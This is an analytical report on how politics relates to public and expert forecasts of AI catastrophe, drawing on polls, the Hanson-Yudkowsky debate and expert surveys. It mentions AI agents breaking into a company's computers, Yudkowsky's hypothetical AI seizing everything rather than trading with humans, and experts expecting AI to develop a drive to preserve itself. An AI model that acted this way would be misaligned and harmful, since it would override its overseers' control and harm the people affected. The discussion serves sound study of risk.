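In September 2026 Americans received unusually direct cues about AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress, and the heads of several rivals agreed. Trump rejected the idea two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) quoted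 him as calling AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. He also said that robots taking over the world was "not going to happen", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Trump denied the danger, when he could have conceded it and argued that competition with China mattered more. His denial gave his supporters a cue about how likely the danger is, as well as about policy. Many people in Politico's September poll had probably answered before they heard of his remarks, so its small gaps over extinction reflect opinion before the cue more than opinion after it. YouGov found a much wider gap a few days later, but Trump's remarks may not explain it, because YouGov asked a different question and the gap may have been just as wide in August.

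Other Republicans took varied positions on AI, so a Republican voter who looked to party leaders for guidance could have come away with several different views. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks, and Representative Jay Obernolte had joined a Democrat in proposing government auditors inside AI companies and a federal "kill switch", the Los Angeles Times reported. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because of China but wanted AI models to be safe. Senator Ted Cruz had favoured "rules and guardrails" but called a slowdown an "impossible endeavor", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Among Democrats, Barack Obama wanted AI at the centre of the party's agenda, and Hillary Clinton said AI was becoming too dangerous for partisanship.

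Political messages about AI had small effects in one large experiment. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

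The statements also brought people's beliefs closer together. Those who began with positive beliefs moved more after the negative statement, and those who began with negative beliefs moved more after the positive one. This is the opposite of what Kahan and his colleagues saw with nanotechnology. But Battiston and colleagues told participants that the statements were fictitious and didn't attribute them to real politicians, so they tested the effect of political arguments, not of party cues. The same argument from Trump or Sanders might well have pushed people's beliefs further apart. The statements also dealt with jobs and growth, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react to claims about AI takeover.

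### Starting from the same premises

Someone's politics rest partly on factual beliefs, such as whether competition prevents any one firm from dominating or whether governments can manage complex technology. If those beliefs are relevant to AI, a consistent person should use them in AI forecasts too. A link between politics and forecasts would then show consistency, whether or not the beliefs were true, whereas all three explanations so far treat it as a distortion.

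The best worked example is a late-2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed over whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson did not rule it out but expected many firms and systems to advance more or less together.

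Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that an imaginary company, UberTool, could use its tools to make better tools, and those to make better ones still, until it could take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team had a working hypertext system by 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

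Hanson added that firms copy one another and buy inputs from one another, so one firm's success spreads to its rivals and suppliers. He thought futurists kept forgetting this when they imagined self-sufficient space colonies, factories that could make everything themselves, and small research groups that could outgrow the world economy. He compared these futurists to people who want to restrict foreign trade because they don't realise how much of their wealth depends on it. He used one premise about interdependence to support both a view of trade policy and a forecast about AI.

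Yudkowsky replied that AI differs from a research team because it can redesign the mind that does the research. Engelbart's tools helped his staff but did not improve their brains. An AI that improved its own design could use the improved design to find the next improvement. He distinguished three kinds of technology. When progress is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead, even if firms keep their discoveries secret. When it is steep, a secretive leader can pull away, but sharing prevents that. When it has "upward cliffs", one more discovery can give its owner the option of taking over the world, however much was shared before. He placed AI in the last category. In his example, an AI indifferent to humans would then compare a gain of 10 from trading with us with a gain of 1,000 from taking everything.

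Hanson answered that almost any new technology can look like a race with one winner, and that people who expect such a race may start one. He wanted a specific reason to think AI would differ from earlier technologies, most of which spread within what he called "systems of peace and property". He mainly doubted that a system would go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in under a week, as he understood the scenario to claim, because that is far faster than any earlier trend would suggest.

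The two men also felt very differently about the outcomes. Yudkowsky called a future without any central authority "obviously abhorrent", because rival powers would waste most of their resources on defence and nobody could stop the worst abuses. Hanson was wary of the conflict that a singleton might require, though he agreed that people might want one if they could choose its type. They came much closer when they discussed what to do if Yudkowsky's forecast were right. Hanson accepted that if one could not prevent every other attempt, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a safe AI first, and he said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. So most of their dispute was about how technologies develop, and changing that premise would have changed much of Hanson's conclusion.

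We can't tell from either man's politics why he believed what he did, even though Hanson is an economist who likes markets and predicted a market. Someone who shares none of Hanson's other opinions can still check his argument against the history of innovation. He did this himself in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), observing that most innovation consists of many small steps with an occasional larger one. He also named evidence that could shift his view, including past innovations in which one big idea greatly improved a system's performance, and important structural differences between human and other primate brains.

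Later events lend some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that leading American companies had begun using their most advanced models to train new ones. This resembles the feedback Yudkowsky described, but several firms are doing it at once, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

Support for free markets also seems compatible with either Hanson's forecast or Yudkowsky's. Libertarians were the largest political group in the 2009 LessWrong survey, yet Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity was much more popular than Hanson's. However, readers of Yudkowsky's own forum aren't a fair sample of libertarians.

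Shared premises affect policy more directly. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) relies on public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people who follow their own interests. On this view, governments have little reason to care about distant disasters and good reason to please small, organised groups. Tabarrok therefore argues that worry about AI safety and support for government control are highly correlated "but they should not be".

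Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, gave similar reasons in a comment on the essay. He wrote that he was averse to very strong controls because of potential totalitarianism, "public choice arguments" and his belief that unaligned AIs (those whose goals differ from ours) would probably have moral value. This is a rare case of someone naming a political premise among their reasons. But Barnett was explaining his view of regulation. He put his p(doom) at not much over 10%, and did not say that public choice theory had lowered it.

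Barnett's estimate of the risk affected his policy view independently of his politics. About 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. Barnett assumed that advanced AI could have saved them, so he counted their deaths as the harm from delaying AI for a year. To be justified, a one-year pause would then have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points, or about a fourteenth of the total if that risk is 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted this threshold for those who care mostly about people alive today, but he expected a pause at the right moment to improve the odds by at least ten points. On Barnett's estimate that was nearly impossible, because it would mean eliminating almost the whole risk. The two could therefore have disagreed about a pause even if they had agreed about government.

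Other replies to Tabarrok show that people with the same political fear can reach opposite conclusions, even on policy. One commenter opposed a pause because he thought government control of AI would almost certainly lead to a totalitarian regime, which he considered worse than extinction. Another, Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, supported a pause partly because he thought AI made totalitarianism more likely.

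### Common causes and selection

Some third trait might influence both politics and expectations of AI. American women lean towards the Democrats, and women in Travis M.'s study were slightly more concerned about AI. Young Americans also lean Democratic, and under-30s were more worried than over-60s about the speed of AI development in the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times. Trust in scientists could be another such trait, because people who trust scientists less will give less weight to their warnings about AI, whatever their own views on taxes or guns.

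Work and money may also help explain the link. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada whom AI would help and harm economically. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups with similar patterns of answers. People who saw AI as a threat to jobs favoured policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists favoured retraining and education. These beliefs lined up with party preferences. A survey taken at one time can't show whether people's prospects at work shaped both their beliefs and their party preference, or whether the party preference came first.

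A trait that is only weakly correlated with party and with fear of AI can explain little of the link between them. If the trait is the only reason the two are correlated, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between party and fear is the product of the trait's correlations with each. A trait with a correlation of 0.2 with both would therefore produce a correlation of only 0.04 between them. The 11-point gap in Politico's poll implies a correlation of 0.12, and a single trait would need correlations of about 0.35 with both party and fear to explain it. Gender and age are much less strongly correlated with party than that, so several traits would have to act together.

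Common causes also explain the largest gaps poorly. Among local officials, party differences over policy remained after Hatz and colleagues controlled for several such traits. Researchers can't randomly assign gender or upbringing, so such controls are usually the best test available, but they can only include traits that someone measured.

Selection, in which politics affects who enters a field even if it doesn't affect what anyone inside concludes, may matter more among experts than among the public. In 2009 dfranke suggested that openness to unusual ideas drew people to both libertarianism and discussions of AI rule. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay imagined that the field had first attracted national security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians". Its members might then have assumed that government should decide, and found it odd to suggest involving companies. A field recruited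 mainly from one political group could agree on a premise that outsiders would challenge, and a survey within the field would find no correlation with politics because everyone in it would have similar politics.

### Telling bias from different starting points

People who reason well can look at the same evidence and disagree more than they did before, if they started from different beliefs. So even if a poll found a strong correlation between conservatism and low estimates of the chance of AI takeover, this would not show whether conservatives were reasoning badly.

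Suppose Anna initially puts the probability that AI systems will eventually seize control at 20%, and Ben puts it at 1%. Both then learn that a group of AI agents has broken into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Both consider this four times as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't. By the rules of probability, each should multiply their odds of a takeover by four.

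| | Before | Odds before | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ben | 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% |

The gap between Anna and Ben grows from 19 points to 46, although they agree completely about what the evidence means. Ben treats the incident exactly as Anna does, though an observer might accuse him of ignoring it.

Ben might also trust the source less. When AI companies asked for regulation in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals. If companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger were real, the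 warnings aren't evidence of danger, and Ben should keep his estimate at 1%. He may be wrong about the companies without protecting his party, though he would be protecting it if he accepted their word when it suited his side.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, explained why experiments often fail to separate these possibilities. Researchers typically give people evidence randomly chosen to favour or offend their party, and find that they judge the favourable evidence less critically. But supporters of different parties start with different beliefs, so the unfavourable evidence is usually also more surprising, and it is reasonable to double-check a surprising result. In the handgun experiment, a participant who already had good grounds for thinking that gun bans work might have suspected a mistake when the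 table suggested otherwise.

Campbell and Kay's experiment avoids much of this problem. They kept the climate forecast the same and assigned the remedy at random, so participants' beliefs about the climate could not have determined which remedy they read. But a Republican who saw the forecast beside a proposal for regulation might have guessed that an activist wrote it, and trusted it less for that reason.

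An experiment on AI could also deal with this. Researchers would first ask participants for their probability of an AI takeover and for the beliefs behind it, such as how fast AI could improve and how much they trust the companies. Everyone would then read the same evidence from the same named source, plus a separate page attributed to someone else. That page would describe either a federal ban or a private remedy as the leading response, with participants randomly assigned to one version. Participants would then give their probability again. If opponents of regulation lowered theirs only after reading about the ban, their dislike of the remedy would be the best explanation. A second version could test party cues by attributing the same forecast to a real Republican or Democrat, though it would be harder to separate trust in the politician from party loyalty.

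Researchers could test for shared premises by asking conditional questions, such as how likely a single system would be to take control if one AI project could double its abilities every hour. Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing when they argued in this way. If a gap between political groups' forecasts disappears when everyone assumes the same premise, their disagreement about the premise explains the gap. People might still have adopted the premise for political reasons, so the test would only partly explain why outlook and forecasts go together.

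### Which explanations fit the polls

Shared premises best explain why American gaps tend to be larger on policy than on likelihood. A belief that government usually makes things worse is a direct reason to oppose an AI agency, but it has little bearing on whether machines could escape human control. The British results fit this explanation less well because they show wider gaps over harms. However, those harms included job losses, to which people's existing beliefs about employers and markets are clearly relevant.

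Solution aversion, by contrast, predicts that groups that disagree strongly about remedies will also come to disagree about the size of the danger. This had barely happened among the local officials. It may have begun among voters, because those who most oppose a pause are also somewhat less likely to see a serious chance of catastrophe. The 11-point gap is consistent with a modest effect.

Democratic voters seem to have overtaken Trump voters in worry about AI since 2023, though the shift may not be real. Beliefs about markets, and traits such as age and gender, change too slowly to explain it. Party cues and trust in whoever is running the government could explain it, because both can reverse within three years. Identity-protective reasoning could then make the new positions hard to change, but only once voters had learned which position their side held.

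The party-cue explanation also gives the clearest prediction. If party cues matter, pollsters who repeat the September question about AI destroying humanity should find a wider gap now that Trump has called the idea a hoax, especially among people who pay attention to politics. If the gap stays near 11 points after months of such remarks, expectations of catastrophe are less open to political influence than opinions about a pause.

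## What do surveys of AI experts show, and what can they not show?

At least one survey has compared AI scientists' politics with the harm they expect from AI. It found only a weak link, but it covered harms such as job losses and threats to personal liberty. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of experts' politics with their estimates of human extinction or AI takeover, including AI Impacts, which has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about the future, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts. Polls of the public can't substitute for this comparison, because AI experts know more about the subject than most voters and may reason about it differently.

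### AI scientists' ideology and the risks they expect

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed authors of AI papers at American institutions in March and April 2022 and analysed 2,199 answers. Respondents placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, once for social issues and once for economic ones. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely AI was to have various effects, including four risks (worsening inequality, giving some people too much power, threatening personal liberties and displacing workers) and four benefits, such as a stronger economy and better health.

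More conservative scientists thought the risks slightly less likely and the benefits slightly more likely. Bao's regression controlled for age, gender, research field, news habits and attitudes to science. If two scientists matched on all of these, but one gave the most liberal answer on both political scales and the other the most conservative, the model would put the conservative's risk rating about 0.8 points lower, though few scientists are that far apart. On a rough calculation from Bao's coefficients, ideology accounts for about 2.5% of the variance in perceived risk, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16. The Politico poll of the public implied a correlation of 0.12. The two surveys asked different questions four years apart, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that politics affects AI scientists' expectations much more or much less than voters'.

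Bao asked how likely the effects were, so the answers are closer to forecasts than most poll answers about AI. They still depend partly on what respondents consider bad, since two people who expect AI to make the same few executives more powerful can disagree about whether that is "too much power". Unlike extinction, these harms also relate to older political disputes, so the link between ideology and p(doom) among AI scientists could be weaker than 0.16. The link could also have grown since, because Bao's survey took place before ChatGPT and long before American politicians began giving cues about superintelligence.

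Attention to political news predicted perceived risk better than either measure of ideology did. Scientists who follow politics may come across more stories about AI doing harm, or those who already worry about harm may follow politics more closely.

Bao also used a statistical method to sort the scientists into groups with similar answers. The largest group, with 41% of respondents, expected both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were sceptics, who expected high risks but smaller benefits. They were the most liberal group on both social and economic issues. But the size of this group depends heavily on the method. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different analysis of the survey, published by Bao and two colleagues in 2025, classed only 9.5% of the scientists as sceptical. The regression result is more dependable because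 it doesn't rely on sorting people into groups.

Other surveys asked experts about risk but can't show whether their answers varied with political outlook. Pew Research Center (2025) asked experts in the United States how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. Its background questions covered age, gender, race, education, employer and years of work on AI, but not party or ideology. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, compared researchers' worries by gender, by sector and by attitudes such as whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a human in every area) was inevitable. They report no comparison by political outlook.

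### Tools or agents

Experts' forecasts are associated with their beliefs about what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and AI safety researchers and found that their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

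The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In Field's results, 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit that figure.)

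Field takes this to mean that teaching the basic concepts would help people communicate about AI safety. That may be right, but familiarity could also result from concern, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Others may have met the arguments early, found them weak and never learned the vocabulary. The sample makes this hard to settle because it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. They knew the concepts well and were much more worried than everyone else, so they could account for much of the overall pattern.

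The split between the two clusters resembles the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which was mostly about how technologies develop. Neither cluster is obviously tied to a political outlook, since a socialist and a conservative can both believe that an off switch will work. But Field grouped the experts by job, not politics, so the survey can't show whether political outlook influences which view of AI a person adopts.

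### Membership of a movement is not political outlook

Critics of AI risk surveys more often complain about effective altruism than about any political party. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and many of them think AI threatens humanity's existence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received funding from Effective Altruism Funds and from Open Philanthropy, an organisation that promotes the movement. Such ties could bias a survey, but they are not evidence that left-right politics shapes the answers.

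Effective altruists lean heavily progressive. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey, conducted for the technology company AE Studio, of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. AE Studio's companion post, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, adds about 250 effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work. About 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent. Two of the alignment researchers and four of the effective altruists were conservatives.

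The group that works on AI risk full time is the less progressive of the two, which suggests that progressive politics isn't what leads people to fear AI. The effective altruists, on average, rated AI risk as a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare, though most still thought it somewhat promising. The comparison is limited because people who take jobs in alignment were presumably worried beforehand, and a rating of how "promising" a cause is isn't a forecast. Still, people who mostly share a political label disagree about how much attention AI deserves.

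A left-right label would also leave out a difference over liberty that may matter more. AE Studio measured how much alignment researchers and effective altruists valued tradition, compassion and liberty. Both groups placed little value on tradition, but the alignment researchers leaned towards valuing liberty and the effective altruists leaned away from it. That difference is closer to the divide Goetz had in mind in 2009, between American libertarians and everyone else.

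Membership of the movement is also a poor stand-in for politics because many people join over their views on subjects such as AI, or pick up opinions on AI from other members. We should therefore expect membership to correlate with estimates of AI risk, whether or not voting Democratic or favouring higher taxes affects those estimates. Someone could leave the movement over AI without changing their politics.

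One of the main disputes among AI experts may be between people on the same side of politics. Some researchers argue that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. In Bao's survey, the sceptics were more worried than any other group that AI would worsen discrimination, and they were also the most liberal. Alignment researchers, many of whom worry about extinction, lean left too. Knowing that an AI expert is progressive therefore isn't enough to tell whether they take extinction or existing harms more seriously.

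AE Studio released its anonymised survey data, so anyone can check whether respondents' politics and risk estimates are correlated. Its seven headline findings don't include such a link. Only four of the alignment researchers surveyed were conservatives, which is too few to learn much about how conservatives in the field think, but it might be possible to compare progressives with libertarians or centrists.

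### Who gets asked, and who replies

No register of AI experts exists, so every research team has to decide whom to count. Bao searched a database of academic papers for American authors. O'Donovan and colleagues took authors from an online archive popular with industry researchers, and three-quarters of those who gave a country worked outside the United States. Pew Research Center recruited from 21 conferences, including some on policy, social science and ethics, and says its results represent only those who responded. AE Studio posted invitations on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised $40 to charity for each eligible response.

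These decisions can tilt a sample politically even when nobody intends it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. If the people who attend those conferences are more liberal than other AI researchers, including them would have moved the sample to the left and probably brought in more concern about discrimination. Recruiting through LessWrong could have a different effect, because almost half the readers who gave their politics in its 2009 survey were libertarians.

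Most of the experts who receive an invitation never take part.

| Survey | Invited | Answers analysed | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 29,655 | 2,199 | 7% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey (reported by Scientific American) | about 20,000 | 2,778 | about 14% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. They analysed answers from about 4% of the people they invited.

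A low response rate does little harm unless the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, which causes nonresponse bias. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 AI researchers, 300 of whom see catastrophe as a serious possibility. These worried researchers are more interested in the subject, so 12% of them reply, compared with 6% of the others. That produces 36 worried respondents and 42 unworried ones, so the survey result would be 46% worried, when the true figure is 30%. Inviting ten times as many researchers, with the same mix of views and the same response rates, would still give 46%.

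When so few of the people invited to a survey reply, the results can differ greatly from the views of the whole group. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half the respondents put the chance of AI causing extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. About 7% of all the researchers invited held that view if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, and about 93% did if every non-respondent would have said 5% or more. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the large number of respondents does not narrow the range between them.

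Political views could also affect who responds to a survey. A conservative who distrusts universities might delete an email from one, and a researcher who dislikes effective altruism might refuse to help a group that it funds. Bao looked for signs of nonresponse bias by comparing scientists who answered the first email with those who replied only after reminders, since late respondents may resemble people who never answer. The two groups were similar in age, gender, job title and attention to news. Bao doesn't mention comparing them by ideology, so a political bias in who responded could have gone unnoticed.

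Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation to the AI Impacts survey, suspected that most of the respondents were junior people, who have less email to deal with. In Bao's data, older scientists rated the risks slightly lower than younger ones did, so a sample with too many young researchers would probably overstate the field's concern. The effect would be small, because the link with age was even weaker than the link with ideology.

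### The argument over AI Impacts' questions

Other critics objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questionnaire. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from the perspective of "the AI-doomer". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He thought the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen or what the AI would be able to do.

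Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' research, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think extinction is a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She didn't want the question to crowd out others. On the group's ties to effective altruism, she said that she had written at length about arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that opinions within AI Impacts were more varied than people think. Her team had tried to address earlier complaints about small samples by inviting more people from more conferences.

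Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair, but it may not change the numbers much. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that anyone will ever build such a machine, and a 5% chance of extinction if they do. The overall chance of extinction from that machine is then 2.5%, which is half the headline figure but still a reason to worry. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because respondents who imagine different machines are answering different questions. Grace's larger sample doesn't solve that problem, or remove the risk that worried researchers reply more often. Still, her defence of asking the question seems right, because otherwise people would have to infer what researchers think from the few who speak in public.

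Wording affects every survey of this kind. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A journalist could give very different impressions of the group by quoting one figure or the other.

Vague wording also leaves room for political views to affect answers, as it does in polls of the public. If liberal experts took Pew Research Center's "major harm to humans" to include discrimination and conservative experts did not, their answers could differ even if they agreed about how likely each harm is. The definition of AGI matters for the same reason. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left it undefined and found that 51% of respondents thought it inevitable. Field defined it as AI that is better at science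 and engineering research than the best human scientists, so the two surveys may not be measuring the same belief.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Two surveys seem to give opposite pictures of what AI researchers believe. In the AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave extinction or a comparable disaster a probability of at least 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. About 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the impact on jobs (7%).

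The two results are compatible, because a person can think something is possible without it being their greatest worry. Imagine 100 researchers who all put the chance of extinction at 5% and are all certain that AI will spread misinformation. If asked for their greatest worry, they might all name misinformation. A survey of worries would show that nobody put extinction first, while a survey of probabilities would show an average of 5%. Many American voters in The Argument's poll likewise thought extinction likely without ranking AI among their top issues.

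The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of them by hand. She acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgement and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories, and some of the people in them probably had an AI takeover in mind. Adding all three to existential risk gives about 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category.

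The low figure makes the 5% harder to rely on. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. Researchers who believed this and ranked their worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. Few do, so many must either rank worries differently, perhaps by how soon or how certain the harm is, or not take their own 5% very seriously. Dietterich doubted that most people who answer such surveys do a careful risk analysis, which supports the second explanation. Some respondents may use "5%" to mean little more than that extinction is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

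O'Donovan and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. Twice as many of their respondents thought AGI was inevitable as thought it was not. Respondents who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). The team wanted to correct what it saw as excessive attention to speculative risks, while AI Impacts wanted to study those risks, and each group chose questions that suited its interests. To find out whether individual researchers hold these views together, someone would have to ask the same people both groups' questions.

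### How a panel's politics could move its forecast

Suppose a survey team asked everyone for a clear probability of catastrophe, but the panel leaned to one side politically. A simple model can show how much that lean could change the result. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, or log-odds of about −2.94. People's estimates range from far below 1% to above 50%, and log-odds suit this range because equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts.

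In a hypothetical example, the average estimate in some reference population, such as all AI researchers, is 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds. With a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 2 in log-odds, about two-thirds of the population would give figures between 0.7% and 28%. That disagreement is wide but not absurd for this subject. The assumed correlation between log-odds and ideology is 0.2, slightly more than Bao's results suggest for social harms. The panel is assumed to be one standard deviation away from the population in ideology, on the side that gives higher estimates.

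The shift in the panel's average is the correlation times the standard deviation of the estimates times the panel's distance in ideology, or 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4. Adding 0.4 to −2.94 gives −2.54, which converts back to a probability of about 7.3%. With a correlation of 0.5, the shift is 1.0 and the panel reports about 12.5%.

With 400 respondents, the sampling error (the typical error due to chance in who is sampled) is 2 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.1, which is only a quarter of the smaller shift. The table shows the range in which the panel's result would fall 95% of the time.

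| Correlation with ideology | Shift in log-odds | Panel's average | Range with 400 respondents | Range with 4,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 4.1–6.0% | 4.7–5.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.3% | 6.1–8.7% | 6.9–7.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12.5% | 10.5–14.8% | 11.9–13.2% |

A larger sample narrows the range around the shifted figure but doesn't correct the shift. At a correlation of 0.2, a panel of 4,000 would wrongly rule out the population's true average of 5% even more firmly than a panel of 400 would, and a reader who looked only at the margin of error would trust the larger panel more.

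Bao's figures suggest a realistic shift may be smaller still. The scientists in that survey averaged 0.8 standard deviations to the liberal side of the scale's midpoint on social issues and 0.4 on economic ones. If ideology were linked to estimates of catastrophe as weakly as it was to the social harms, such a panel would put the chance of catastrophe at about 6.2% where a panel centred on the midpoint would put it at 5%. This is only a guide, because nobody has measured the link for catastrophe. Individual experts in the model differ from one another by far more than the two panels do.

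The reference population's average can also be wrong. In the example, a politically typical group of researchers would give an average estimate of 5%, but if the real risk were 10%, the unrepresentative panel's 7.3% would be closer. Correcting a panel's political balance would make it a better guide to what researchers think, but no survey of their opinions can show whether they are right about AI.

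## Has politics distorted expert judgement in other fields?

Experts' politics have slightly shifted their judgement in at least one field where researchers could check the results, economic growth forecasting. In other fields, the evidence is disputed or concerns questions with no known answer. None of these cases involves AI, but they show how political beliefs can enter expert work and how much they reduce its accuracy.

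### Immigration researchers with the same data

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 158 social scientists, in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers indicated on a seven-point scale whether their country should tighten or relax its immigration laws. The teams then reproduced a published study that had found no effect, and extended it as they saw fit.

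They produced 1,253 estimates, which varied widely. At the 10th percentile, a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population cut support for welfare programmes by 7 percentage points, while at the 90th it raised support by 5.

Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. After adjusting for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, they found that the pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 8.5 points higher than the anti-immigration teams', which made immigration look better for the welfare state. But ideology and these other traits together explained only about 7% of the variance in the estimates.

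The teams seem to have reached different results by choosing different methods. For example, they had to decide whether to count all immigrants in a country or only each year's net arrivals, which countries to include, and whether to combine attitudes to pensions, health care and other programmes into one score. Combinations of five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. Each choice is defensible on its own, so someone reading a single team's paper would probably not notice anything wrong.

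An earlier analysis of the experiment found no link between ideology and the teams' results, but it controlled for the teams' methods. If ideology affects results by leading researchers to choose certain methods, controlling for methods hides the effect.

The main objection, made by Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, is that the result depends on a coding error. They argue that the error effectively excluded four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the result. The adjustment for discipline gives each category of team its own baseline. If a category contains only one team, the baseline fits that team exactly, so the team can't affect the estimate for ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl coded the disciplines differently, the ideology effect was no longer statistically significant.

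The adjustment matters because the unadjusted gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was only 3.3 points. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that supports the critics, quotes them as saying that such a pattern is often a sign of a badly specified model. The critics ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

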